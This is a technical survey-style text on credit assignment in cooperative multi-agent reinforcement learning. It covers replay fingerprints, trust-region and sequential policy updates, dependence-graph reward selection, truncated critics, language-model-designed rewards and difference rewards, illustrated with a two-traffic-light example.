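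### Correcting or labelling old experience

Replay makes non-stationarity worse. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), notes that earlier researchers responded by disabling replay or keeping only recent rounds, which wastes data and can make training unstable. It proposes two alternatives.

Importance weighting corrects old data for changes in the neighbours' behaviour. The memory stores the probability of the neighbours' actions with each round. At replay, the algorithm multiplies the training error by the current probability of those actions divided by the stored one. If D used to release 20% of the time and now releases 90% of the time, rounds in which D released get a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and rounds in which it held get 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weighted average for U's release is 0.2 × 4.5 × (−2) + 0.8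 × 0.125 × (−14) = −3.2, which is the correct value for D's current behaviour.

Weighting old rounds to correct for changes in neighbours' policies requires access to every neighbour's policy, and the weights for several neighbours multiply. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, a thousand old rounds with one changed neighbour are worth about 250 fresh ones. If ten neighbours have each changed this much, a million old rounds are worth less than one fresh round. The correction is also only approximate when agents cannot see the full state.

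The other method keeps the old data as they are but labels them. Foerster and colleagues add two numbers to each agent's observation, the training iteration and the current exploration rate, and call the label a fingerprint. The critic can then learn that releasing was worth −11.6 at an early stage and −3.2 at a later one, instead of averaging the two. Two numbers can be enough because the critic only has to account for the policies the neighbours passed through in this training run, not every policy they might have.

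They tested both methods in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each soldier in fights of three against three and five against five. Ordinary replay did better than no replay, despite the outdated data. Fingerprints greatly improved results for networks without memory, while importance weights helped only slightly and added nothing when combined with fingerprints. For networks with memory the gains were smaller, and neither method helped in the three-against-three fights. Those networks could already infer an episode's age from how randomly its agents behaved.

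A fingerprint of this kind shows when a round took place but does not describe what the neighbours were doing. If the city installs a new controller at D, U's critic has no input that marks the change. Chu and colleagues have neighbouring agents send each other their latest action probabilities. These would reflect the new controller, but the agents must communicate during operation. Chu and colleagues tested this method on traffic signals and vehicle platoons.

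### Critics that see the other agents' actions

A critic that takes every agent's action as input doesn't need to average over what the neighbours might do. For the two lights, it learns the four team rewards, which don't depend on D's policy. When D goes from 20% to 90%, the training program can get U's correct values without new data by putting the new probability into −14 + 12p and −10 + 4p. Such a critic can also compare one agent's possible actions while the others' stay fixed, which is the basis of counterfactual baselines.

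A critic that takes the joint action as input can separate the effects of the neighbours' current actions from those of the environment. In tasks with many steps, however, the value of a joint action includes later rewards, which depend on how the neighbours will act from then on. The critic therefore still goes out of date as policies change.

The number of joint actions also grows quickly with the number of agents. For seven agents with six actions each, Matignon and colleagues count 42 values per state if each agent learns only about its own actions, while a table of joint actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936.

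Agents can learn the value of every joint action and still fail to coordinate. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with agents that observed their partner's actions and learned the value of each combination. The better-informed agents did little better, because they still chose the best response to their partner's past actions. In the climbing game, they would learn that both agents choosing a gives a reward of 11, but would still avoid a while their partner plays b.

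Agents did better when they used that knowledge to explore. In a related game with two equally good outcomes and a penalty for mixing them, Claus and Boutilier scored each action by its best possible payoff, weighted by the chance that the partner would make the matching choice. Agents that explored this way reached one of the two best outcomes every time, whereas ordinary exploration sometimes ended at a payoff of 2 instead of 10. Claus and Boutilier described these experiments as preliminary.

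### Limiting how far all the policies move

Training can also limit how fast the neighbours' policies change. If D's release probability can rise by at most 0.05 per update, it takes at least 14 updates to go from 20% to 90%, and the gap between U's two actions changes by at most 0.4 points each time. U's estimates may then be able to keep up with the changes in D's policy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, does something like this for a single agent. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one and removes the incentive to move their ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1.1. Multi-agent versions usually apply the range to each agent separately. But ten agents that each change a little can change a neighbour's environment a lot, so Sun and colleagues argue that the limit should apply to the total change. They prove that, for each agent,

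improvement ≥ [G − 2NγξΔ/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

G is the sum of the gains predicted from the old data for all the agents' updates, N is the number of agents, and ξ is the largest possible size of an advantage. Δ is the sum of the distances that all the policies move, so D's change from 20% to 90% would contribute 0.7.

Sun and colleagues present this as a guarantee of steady improvement, but it only limits the damage that a joint update can do, and this limit shrinks with the size of the update. The predicted gains G cannot exceed 2ξΔ, because each agent's gain is at most ξ times the total change in its action probabilities. The penalty is larger than 2ξΔ whenever Nγ is greater than 1 − γ, which for two agents means any discount factor above one third. At the discount factors people normally use, the right-hand side is therefore never positive, so the bound doesn't show that the update will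 help.

Sun and colleagues' experiments give better support to the practical advice. One way to limit the team's total policy change is to divide the limit equally among the agents, so that each agent's share shrinks as the team grows. In StarCraft, with a fixed range of 0.1 either side of 1, the total change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Performance improved steadily with that range on four maps, but soon stopped improving with ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, especially when there were many agents. For teams of 10 and 27, Sun and colleagues recommend even smaller ranges, such as 0.03 to 0.08. A range of 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight to learn effectively.

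Ratios can still move outside the range. With a setting of 0.1, they went above 1.2, and they grew with the number of times the algorithm reused each batch of data. Dividing the range equally may also not be best, since limiting the ratio for the whole joint action worked better than limiting each agent's, even with 27 agents. An equal division would also slow D's learning, which strongly affects U, as much as that of a junction across town that affects no other agent.

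### Updating one agent at a time

If agents update in turn, each can take account of the changes that the others have just made. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), turns this idea into two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO. They rest on a way of splitting the advantage of a joint action:

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + ⋯ + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

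In any cooperative Markov game, the joint advantage can be written as a sum with one term per agent, taking the agents in sequence. Each term is the value added by that agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the actions of the agents after it. The value after each agent is the starting point for the next, so the intermediate values cancel and leave the joint advantage.

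Suppose both lights choose at random, for an average of −8, and then both release, for −2. The joint advantage is 6.

| Order | Expected team reward after each choice | Credit to U | Credit to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, then D | −8 → −8 → −2 | 0 | 6 |
| D, then U | −8 → −4 → −2 | 2 | 4 |

If light U comes first in the order, it gets no credit, because releasing is no better than holding when light D acts at random. If D has already committed to releasing, U's release adds 2. Each light's credit is exact for a given order but can change when the order does.

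To use this split, the algorithms collect a batch of rounds with the current policies, estimate the joint advantage of each round and put the agents in a random order. The first agent updates its policy. The algorithm then multiplies each joint advantage by the ratio of the new probability of the first agent's action to the old one, and the second agent updates using these adjusted scores. For each later agent, the algorithm multiplies the joint advantages by one such ratio for every agent that has already updated.

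If D updates first and raises its release probability from 50% to 70%, rounds in which D released get a weight of 1.4 and the others get 0.6. With these weights, U's average score from the same batch of data is 2.4 for releasing and 0.8 for holding, which correctly favours releasing. Before D's update both averages were zero, so U would have had no reason to change. In the game where both agents switched to 1 and got −1, the second agent would take the first's switch into account and stay at 0, and the team would get 2.

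Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's return never falls if the advantages are exact and each update's objective includes a large enough penalty for changing the policy. This penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for small changes shrinks with the square of the change. A small enough step in a good direction therefore produces a real gain, unlike in the bound for simultaneous updates. However, the theory sets the multiple at 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, or 39,600 times that advantage at γ = 0.99, which would make learning extremely slow. HATRPO therefore uses an adjustable limit on the average divergence instead, and HAPPO uses PPO's limit on ratios. Both use estimated advantages, so an update can still lower the return.

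In simulated robots with a separate agent for each body part, both algorithms did better than two multi-agent versions of PPO, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. Part of that lead may have come from the PPO versions making all agents share one policy, rather than from the order of updates. Sharing a policy can severely hurt performance when agents need different roles. On three StarCraft maps every method won all its games, so those tests did not show which was better.

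Sequential updating needs a central trainer with access to every agent's action probabilities, and agents late in the order get noisier scores because their weights are products of many ratios. The updates also cannot run in parallel, but Zhong and colleagues measured the extra computing time and concluded that it need not be a concern. Le and Ta list sequential updates and Sun and colleagues' limits among the existing ways to cope with noisy global rewards, though neither makes the reward itself less noisy. *DICE* (2026) applies related theory to teams of language models and proves that the team's objective rises at each step when a divergence penalty limits the change in policy.

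Kuba and colleagues also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria if the agents update in random order. But in the climbing game, both agents choosing b is already a Nash equilibrium. Neither can gain by changing its action first, so updating in turn leaves them with a payoff of 7 instead of 11.

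## Choosing whose rewards each agent should learn from

Besides changing how the agents update, the designer can change the reward each agent learns from. An agent can learn from its own reward, the rewards of the agents it affects, or the reward of the whole team.

The choice matters most while the agents are still poorly coordinated. Suppose D releases only 20% of the time, and the city also has the hundred unrelated junctions from the earlier example. The last column of the table shows how many times U has to try each action before the gap between them equals two standard errors.

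| Rewards U learns from | Releasing minus holding | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|
| U's own | −1.8 − (−6) = +4.2 | 1 |
| U's and D's | −11.6 − (−9.2) = −2.4 | 18 |
| The whole city's | −2.4 | about 1,270 |

If U learns only from its own reward, it learns almost immediately to release, which loses the team 2.4 points a round. If it learns from the whole city's reward, it needs 1,270 tries to learn not to release, and D's policy will probably have changed by then. If it learns from the sum of its own reward and D's, it learns not to release about seventy times faster than with the city's reward.

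Agent U's total should include only the rewards of agents that U can affect. If a junction sends many cars to U but its own delay never depends on U, its reward adds only noise to U's total. Choosing rewards this way therefore requires a directed graph of which agents affect which others, and a map of which junctions are close together may not be enough.

*Distributed Value Functions* (Schneider, Wong and colleagues, 1999) proposed an early compromise, in which each node in a network receives only its own reward but also learns from its neighbours' current estimates of future rewards. Another compromise is a spatial discount factor, which gives less weight to the rewards of more distant agents.

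### How many trials a team reward requires

*On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) shows that a shared reward makes learning harder partly because it gives the learner less information. The proof uses an easy problem with one state and one step. Each of n agents has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the learner sees only the average of the n rewards.

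That average can take only n + 1 different values. After m trials there are at most (n + 1)ᵐ possible records, so a learner without randomness can end up with at most that many different policies. Now suppose a coin flip decides which action is right for each agent. Any one policy gets about half of them right, and its chance of getting nearly all of them right shrinks exponentially with n. With too few trials, the possible final policies probably don't include a good one. To come within 0.05 of the best average reward, a learner needs at least

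m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials in the worst case. Bagnell and Ng also extend the result to learners that use randomness.

For 100 agents, the formula gives only 7 trials. For 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, Bagnell and Ng suggest that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days, but their formula gives a minimum of only about 2,800. That is still impractically long, at more than seven years. If each agent could see its own reward, one trial would be enough in this problem, because a reward of 0 would show that the other action is right.

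For systems with many steps, Bagnell and Ng proved that local rewards can reduce the number of trials to the order of log n for n agents, and log n only doubles when n goes from 100 to 10,000. Their method records what happens to each agent for each combination of its neighbours' states and its own action. It uses these records to estimate a table of transition probabilities and rewards for each agent, then computes a joint policy from the complete model. The logarithm appears because all n tables have to be accurate at once, and a few more trials make an error in any one of them much less likely.

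This result requires the learner to know which agents are neighbours and to explore every local situation often enough. The number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood, and computing the joint policy may still take a very long time.

The method also uses local rewards only as data, and the policy it computes maximises the team's total reward. Agents that each maximise their own reward can learn as quickly but fall short of that maximum. Bagnell and Ng tested simpler learners of this kind on a ring of computers, where one machine's failure makes its neighbours more likely to fail and the agents decide when to reboot. A learner using only neighbourhood rewards needed about the same number of examples at every size up to more than 100 agents, while a learner using the global reward learned more slowly as the ring grew. Bagnell and Ng note that the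 faster learner is not guaranteed to find the best cooperative policy.

### Dropping rewards that an action cannot have reached

Le and Ta aim for the learning speed of local rewards while keeping the team's objective. The team's return is the sum of the agents' returns, so agent U's effect on it is also a sum, with one term per agent. Training U on its own reward keeps only U's term, while training it on the team reward keeps every term, including many that are zero on average but very noisy. Le and Ta use the dependence graph to remove the parts that must be zero on average.

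Their method changes the policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to a policy's parameters raises the return fastest. For agent j's effect on agent i's return, the formula is

∇ⱼJᵢ = E[∇log πⱼ(aⱼ | sⱼ) · Σ γᵏ rᵢ(k)] / (1 − γ),

where the sum starts at k = Tⱼᵢ. The factor ∇log πⱼ is the direction that makes agent j's chosen action more likely, and rᵢ(k) is agent i's reward k steps later. An ordinary policy gradient starts the sum at k = 0. Tⱼᵢ is the first meeting time, or the length of the shortest chain of edges from agent j to agent i. It is zero for an agent's effect on itself. If no chain exists, it is infinite and all of agent i's rewards drop out.

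Before the meeting time, agent j's action makes no difference to agent i's rewards. Multiplying such a reward by ∇log πⱼ gives zero on average, because the probabilities of agent j's actions always add up to one:

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Suppose U releases cars half the time, and its release probability is the only parameter. Then ∇log π is +2 when U releases and −2 when it holds. If D loses 12 points before any of U's cars can have arrived, that loss adds −24 to U's gradient estimate when U releases and +24 when it holds. These contributions average to zero, so leaving the loss out removes noise without changing the average estimate.

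The argument assumes that an agent's own state shows which agents can affect it next. Suppose instead that U can send cars to D or divert them, and that the graph contains an edge between U and D only when U sends them. Training would then count D's reward when U sends cars but ignore it when U diverts them, which would bias the comparison between the two actions. Le and Ta acknowledge that real tasks often break this assumption, for example when an agent outside another's field of view suddenly moves into it.

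They also compare how many samples training needs to bring the gradient close to zero. For N agents, the bound is proportional to N³ with the ordinary gradient and to N · Γ with the graph-based gradient, and the other factors are the same. Γ is the sum of γ^Tⱼᵢ over all pairs of agents, including each agent with itself, using the largest expected value that any policy can produce. If no agent affects another, Γ equals N and the graph reduces the bound by a factor of N. If every agent affects every other at the next step, Γ is close to N² and the graph barely reduces the bound.

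For example, suppose a street has 100 lights and an effect travels one light per step in either direction. At γ = 0.9, Γ is 1,720 instead of 10,000, so the bound is 5.8 times smaller. At γ = 0.99, it is only 1.4 times smaller, because distant rewards keep most of their weight. If an effect takes eight steps to reach the next light, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 4.6 times smaller. The method therefore helps most where effects travel slowly compared with how far ahead the agents plan.

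The proof wrongly assumes that the squared length of a sum of gradients is always at most the sum of their squared lengths. Using the standard inequality instead multiplies both bounds by N, so their ratio is unchanged for a fixed graph. A gradient close to zero also does not guarantee a good policy, as the climbing game shows.

### Learning the dependence graph

A missing edge in the graph removes real effects and biases the gradient, while an unnecessary edge only adds noise. Le and Ta's upper bound on this bias is proportional to the error in the transition probabilities that the graph implies, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)². That multiplier is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak when agents plan far ahead.

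When the graph is unknown, Le and Ta estimate it with a reverse model, which infers an agent's action from what happened afterwards. One network predicts agent j's action from agent j's state alone. Another also receives agent i's state before and after the action. The method then compares the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the two predictions, and draws an edge from j to i if

H(aⱼ | sᵢ, sⱼ, s′ᵢ) / H(aⱼ | sⱼ) < 0.9.

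The method draws an edge from agent j to agent i only if what happened to i removes more than 10% of the uncertainty about j's action. If U releases cars at random half the time, its action has one bit of uncertainty. A wave of cars arriving at D removes most of that uncertainty, so the method draws an edge from U to D. A queue across town removes none of it, so the method draws no edge from U to the agent there. Le and Ta chose the threshold of 0.9 by hand and used it in all their experiments. A threshold of 0 would remove every edge between agents and leave only local rewards.

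A fixed cut-off on mutual information would exclude any agent that had become predictable, and using a ratio avoids this. But if U releases 99% of the time, both entropies are close to zero, so a small error in either network can push the ratio across the threshold.

Agents that merely observe each other can look connected, because one agent's observation reveals what the other did. Le and Ta therefore train an encoder to keep only the information relevant to an agent's own action. They also give a small weight to the rewards that the graph would exclude, so a missed edge weakens the credit without removing it. In their settings, this is 5% of the normal weight.

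The main test was level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents and food items have levels. A group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. Le and Ta used two versions of PPO, one in which each critic sees only its own agent's observation (IPPO) and one with a centralised critic (MAPPO). The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

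| Algorithm | Local rewards | Team reward | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

These averages combine two kinds of task. In three standard scenarios, agents received rewards according to their contribution, and local rewards consistently worked better than the team reward. In the other three, collecting food required at least two agents, but only the highest-level agent received the reward, and local rewards failed in two of these scenarios. Using only local rewards or only the team reward was therefore likely to do badly in part of the test, and the size of the graph's lead depends on the mix of scenarios. The same method and threshold worked in both kinds of task, which is a more useful finding than the size of the lead.

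The learned graph did almost as well as one that Le and Ta made by hand, which linked each agent to at most the two closest agents within two squares. In foraging, a simple distance rule therefore captures most of the links that matter.

In another experiment, Le and Ta supplied the correct graph for a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks. The graph's advantage over the team reward grew with the number of agents. However, they had added independent random noise to every agent's reward to make credit assignment harder, so the noise in the team reward also grew with the number of agents. This favoured any method that left out some of the rewards.

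On SMAClite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft combat tests, the learned graph brought no overall improvement. In most of the six scenarios, it performed about as well as MAPPO with the team reward. Le and Ta give two possible reasons. First, the theory requires a soldier's own observation to show who is about to affect it, which may not be true here. Second, the reverse model looks only for the effects of other agents' actions and ignores the effects of their states, but an enemy's behaviour may depend more on where a soldier is standing than on what the soldier does in that step. They attribute the unstable learning of all the MAPPO versions to poorly chosen training settings, so the lack of improvement could be due to the graph, the settings or both.

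### How far away a critic has to look

The meeting time limits which rewards count. A critic for a large network also needs a limit on its inputs, since it cannot cover every joint state and action. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) proved in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* that an agent's action value depends less on more distant agents in the graph.

Their model assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its neighbours and its own action, and that each agent acts on its own state. Suppose two situations are identical within κ steps of agent i in the graph but differ further away. An effect can cross only one edge per time step, so agent i's rewards have the same distribution in both situations for the first κ steps after the present one. The two can differ only from step κ + 1 onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, each later reward can differ by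 at most r̄, and the total discounted difference is at most

r̄γ^(κ+1) + r̄γ^(κ+2) + ⋯ = r̄γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ).

More generally, Qu and colleagues say that exponential decay holds when this difference is at most cρ^(κ+1) for some constant c and some rate ρ below 1. The argument above gives c = r̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ.

A truncated action value uses this property. It takes only the states and actions within κ steps of agent i as inputs and averages over everything further away, with any choice of weights. Its error is at most cρ^(κ+1). To update its policy, each agent adds up the truncated action values of all agents within κ steps, so in effect it learns from its neighbourhood's rewards, or only from its own when κ = 0.

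The strength of the general bound depends heavily on the discount factor γ. With rewards up to 1, the largest possible action value is 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Error bound at κ = 5 | κ for a bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 94 | 229 |

At γ = 0.99, this bound allows an error of almost the entire range for a critic that uses information from up to five junctions away. The true error may be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, in which a distant change turns every later reward from the best possible into the worst.

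The bound is tighter if the effect of past states fades quickly. Suppose that under any policy, the distribution of each agent's state and action is within c′μᵗ of its long-run distribution after t steps. Qu and colleagues then prove decay at the faster rate ρ = γμ, with c = 2c′r̄/(1 − γμ). For γ = 0.99, κ = 5 and c′ = 1, the bound falls from 94 to 9.2 if μ = 0.9, and to about 0.06 if μ = 0.5. The effect may fade quickly enough in a quiet road network, where queues clear within a few cycles. It may not in a saturated network, where a queue can last for hours, and saturation is also when distant junctions affect each other most.

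Larger neighbourhoods require much more memory, because the algorithm of Qu and colleagues stores a separate value for each combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood. If every junction on a square grid has two states and two actions, a table for κ = 1 covers five junctions and has 1,024 entries. At κ = 2 it has about 67 million. At κ = 5 it would need more than 10³⁶ entries, although the general bound would still allow an error of half the range at γ = 0.9. On a grid, such tables are practical only for very small neighbourhoods, where the general bound guarantees little.

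Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, replace the table to handle continuous states and actions. They write the neighbourhood's transition probabilities as a product of two sets of features, one for the current states and actions and one for the next states. The expected future value is then a weighted sum of the first set, so the critic only has to learn the weights. In simulations of building heating and coupled oscillators, this worked better than a general-purpose neural network.

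### Pruning the neighbourhood

Many of the variables within a neighbourhood may also be irrelevant. A nearby junction's state might include the queue for each turn, but only the cars turning towards D can affect D's delay. *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSAC, a method meant to remove irrelevant variables before training the critic.

GSAC first estimates from recorded data which variables directly affect each part of an agent's next state. It then works backwards from the agent's reward, keeping the variables that affect the reward directly, then the neighbours' variables that affect those one step earlier, and so on for κ steps. The critic ignores everything else by setting it to a fixed value. A similar procedure reduces the inputs of each policy.

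Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most three times the bound for ordinary truncation. This factor, which they describe as only a constant, matters when the original bound is already loose. At γ = 0.9 and κ = 5, the new bound is 15.9, although no action value can exceed 10. The bound becomes informative only at κ = 10 for γ = 0.9, and at κ = 109 for γ = 0.99. In return, the smaller set of inputs makes it easier to visit every relevant situation, so the critic needs less data.

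The amount of data needed to find the causal links grows almost in proportion to the number of variables. It also grows with the inverse square of the weakest link's strength, so halving that strength quadruples the data needed. The proof also assumes that effects never cancel out exactly, because a real link would not show up in the data if they did.

GSAC also adapts to new conditions by estimating a hidden parameter that differs between environments. Liang and colleagues trained it on simulated wireless networks with parameter values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then tested it at 0.65 on grids of three sizes. In the first 30 episodes, it did better than a policy trained on several tasks, a policy that continued training in the new environment, and a policy trained there from scratch. Those policies also adapted differently from GSAC, so the comparison does not show how much the pruning helped.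 Liang and colleagues say the main limitation is that they tested GSAC only in tabular settings with full observation.

In *GRA*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) select rewards as well as inputs. Their method, graph-based reward aggregation, uses a learning graph that links each agent to every agent whose reward its policy can affect. They show that when one agent changes its policy, the summed return of its linked agents changes by the same amount as the whole team's return. The agent can therefore ignore the rewards of agents it isn't linked to without changing its objective.

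Each agent's training score uses the plain sum of the linked agents' rewards. An attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, combines the same rewards into an extra input for the critic. Another network combines observations from up to three links away. In a variant for decentralised training, each agent uses only information from its direct neighbours. Tang and colleagues report that even this variant outperformed MAPPO and MADDPG, an older method in which each agent's critic receives all the observations and actions.

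The algorithm as written gives the critic the reward that the agents' latest actions have just earned, which can prevent the agents from learning. In the two-light game, which lasts one step, the critic could use this reward to predict the return perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and neither light would learn. Tang and colleagues report that the extra input helped in their tasks, perhaps because most of the return in a longer task comes after the current step.

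The equality between the linked agents' returns and the team's return also holds only if the graph includes delayed effects. In a city where congestion can eventually spread from any junction to any other, every agent belongs in every sum, so the method removes no rewards. Le and Ta make the same criticism of earlier methods that drop only the agents an action can never reach. Using meeting times still helps in such a city, because it removes the rewards that come before an action's effect can arrive.

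### Reward programs written by language models

Often the designer also has to decide what the individual rewards should be. Many tasks reward only final success, which is rare early in training, so designers add smaller rewards for useful steps and must choose which agents receive them. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model write and revise such rewards as short programs, and tested how much the choice of recipient matters.

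Their clearest evidence comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the cooks. One has to pass ingredients across it, and only the other can put them in the pot. The game's built-in extra rewards go to whichever cook performs the rewarded action, so the supplier gets none when the other cook fills the pot.

With these rewards, the average return was 0.4, compared with 65.6 when Urgun and Gungor divided the same rewards equally between the cooks. They repeated the test with the best program that the language model had found, which gave 4.5 points to the cook who filled the pot and 1.5 to the supplier. Giving all 6 points to the cook at the pot kept the team's total reward for the same events unchanged, but it lowered the return by 67.7 points, to 0.4, and reduced useful ingredient placements from 13.8 to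 2.1 per episode. The supplier stopped supplying once it received no share of the credit for placements.

This effect occurs only if the learner keeps the agents' rewards separate. If every agent learned from the team's total, moving points from one cook to the other would not change what they learn.

To find better rewards, Urgun and Gungor gave the language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, measurements of the incentives that each program creates. In Overcooked, one measurement replays a recorded situation and compares an agent's reward for a useful or useless action with its reward for standing still. The built-in rewards gave 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, even one that no customer had ordered. In 150 test episodes, the cooks delivered 407 soups. None was valid, and 386 contained a single onion.

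The model first added penalties for invalid soups, which stopped the cooks from making them but left the return in the development run at zero. The return rose only once the supplier also received some of the credit. Sharing credit for useful ingredients raised it to 110.7, and also crediting the supplier when a cook collected a valid soup raised it to 128.7.

Urgun and Gungor then trained new agents with the selected programs. They compared the results with those from a hand-written reward and from two other ways of using the same language model. One gave the model only training statistics and earlier results. The other gave it tools for inspecting and testing programs but no incentive measurements. The table shows averages over five training runs for two Overcooked layouts and level-based foraging.

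| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Model with training statistics | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Model with tools and measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

Using the measurements gave the highest average in all three tasks, but some of the differences are uncertain. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for the gain over the hand-written reward ran from −8.8 to 50.3. With twice as much training, the lead over the model that saw only training statistics shrank to 4.9 (168.0 against 163.1). Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so part of a method's lead could come from finding a good program by luck.

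Urgun and Gungor designed the measurements by hand for each game. In foraging, they grouped recorded moves by whether each move brought both agents closer to the same food. The hand-written reward gave an agent 0.056 on average for approaching its own nearest food while making the shared target harder to reach. The revised program penalized such moves by 0.010 and raised the reward for progress towards a shared target from 0.031 to 0.086. With only two agents, it was easy to see who had helped whom. In a network of a hundred junctions, a designer would first need a dependence graph to know which agents should share the credit for an event.

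## Crediting an agent by removing it from the team

Instead of deciding by hand who shares the credit for each event, a designer can derive an agent's credit from the team reward. The training program takes the reward the team earned and subtracts the reward it would have earned without that agent. The result is the agent's difference reward:

Δᵢ = G(s, a) − G(s, a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

Agent i can be credited with G(s, a) − G(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)), the team reward minus what it would have been if a fixed default cᵢ had replaced i's action. Here G is the team reward in state s, a is the joint action, and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call this difference the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.

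The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action. If agent i switches to another action while everything else stays the same, only G(s, a) changes, so the difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team reward. An agent that raises its difference reward therefore raises the team reward too. The plain team reward also has this property, but it is noisier because it includes contributions the agent does not affect, which cancel in the difference reward.

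With holding as the default, the two lights get these rewards:

| U | D | U's difference reward | D's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | 0 | 0 |
| hold | release | 0 | 4 |
| release | hold | −4 | 0 |
| release | release | 4 | 12 |

U loses points when its release hurts the team and gains points when its release helps. If only one light releases, U's release is worth −4 and D's is worth 4. Releasing together adds another 8 points, and each light gets credit for all 8, so U's reward is 4 and D's is 12. These rewards sum to 16, although the team gained only 8 over both holding. This double counting does no harm in training, because the credits don't have to add up to any particular total.

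In the earlier case where D releases 20% of the time and the city has a hundred unrelated junctions, the difference reward reduces the number of times U must try each action from about 1,270 to about 7. This is because the noise from the unrelated junctions cancels out, along with part of D's fluctuation. The noise cancels only if both terms use the same random events. If a simulator draws new traffic for the second term, the noise from the unrelated junctions adds up instead.

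The guarantee also covers only changes by one agent at a time, so agents can still get stuck at a mediocre outcome, as in the climbing game.

### What takes the agent's place

It is often unclear what removing an agent means. A junction without its traffic light could be an uncontrolled crossing or a closed road. Replacing the agent's action with a default, such as holding the current signal, is easier to simulate because the light can take that action.

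The choice of default action changes the size of an agent's credit but not the ranking of its actions. If releasing were the default, both lights would get a credit of 0 when both release. U would get −4 for holding while D releases, so releasing would still be 4 points better for U.

An unrealistic default can still slow learning badly. Suppose the simulator treats a missing U as a flood of uncontrolled traffic, which gives the team −100 when D holds and 0 when D releases. If D holds, U gets 86 for releasing and 90 for holding. If D releases, U gets −2 for releasing and −6 for holding. The gaps between U's actions are correct, but D's choice changes U's reward by about 90 points. With D releasing 20% of the time, U needs about 1,900 tries of each action, more than it needs with the whole city's reward. U's reward is also useless as a measure of its contribution, since U gets 86 points for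 a release that lowered the team's reward by 4.

Wolpert and Tumer note that the choice of default action affects performance, but that a wide range of choices makes no difference to whether the method beats the team reward. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) proposed the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average result over the agent's possible actions instead of the result of one fixed action. This and a new variant of the wonderful life utility performed significantly better than their earlier rewards. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the aristocrat utility gives a clearer signal, but a fixed default is easier to compute.

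When actions have lasting effects, replacing only the action leaves its later effects in the record. For example, cars that U releases now may still be in D's queue several steps later. Wolpert and Tumer prove their guarantee for a version that replaces everything the action affects, at all later times, with fixed values. The altered history does not have to be physically possible. It could delete U's cars from D's queue but leave D's signal timing as it was, although D would have reacted to the shorter queue. The subtracted term can therefore be computed without simulation, from the record of what happened, the formula for the team reward and a list of what the action affects. However, it is no longer a prediction of what would have happened without U.

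### Choosing a night at the bar

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) describes a classic experiment with difference rewards, using a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents independently choose one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x visitors earns the team x·e^(−x/6) points, which is highest at six visitors. Six visitors on every night would account for only 42 agents, so the other 126 have to go where they lower the team's score the least.

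Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night, updated the estimate for the night it had just attended, and usually chose nights with high estimates. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards, averaging over 50 runs: the team reward, the difference reward (with "attends no night" as the default), and an equal share of the points earned on the agent's own night.

The difference reward and the team reward both led to the best possible result, but the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In an easier version where only one night earned points, the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. Equal shares gave poor results that became worse over time.

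After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the agents with difference rewards had put six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. They earned 13.05 points a week, compared with 6.01 for agents with the team reward and 3.25 for agents with equal shares.

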